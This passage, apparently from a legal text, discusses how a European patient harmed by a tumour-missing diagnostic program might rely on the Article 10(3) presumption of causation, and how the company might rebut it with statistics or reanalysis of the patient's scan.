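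A European patient might succeed with the weaker figures. Once the patient has proved a defect, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Late diagnosis is typical of a program that misses tumours. The company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that two in three such patients would have had the same result with the old scanners, but no court has decided whether such a statistic is enough. The patient's own scan might be better evidence, if the hospital kept it. Experts could convert the image to resemble one from an old scanner and run the original program on it again, although the conversion might introduce errors.
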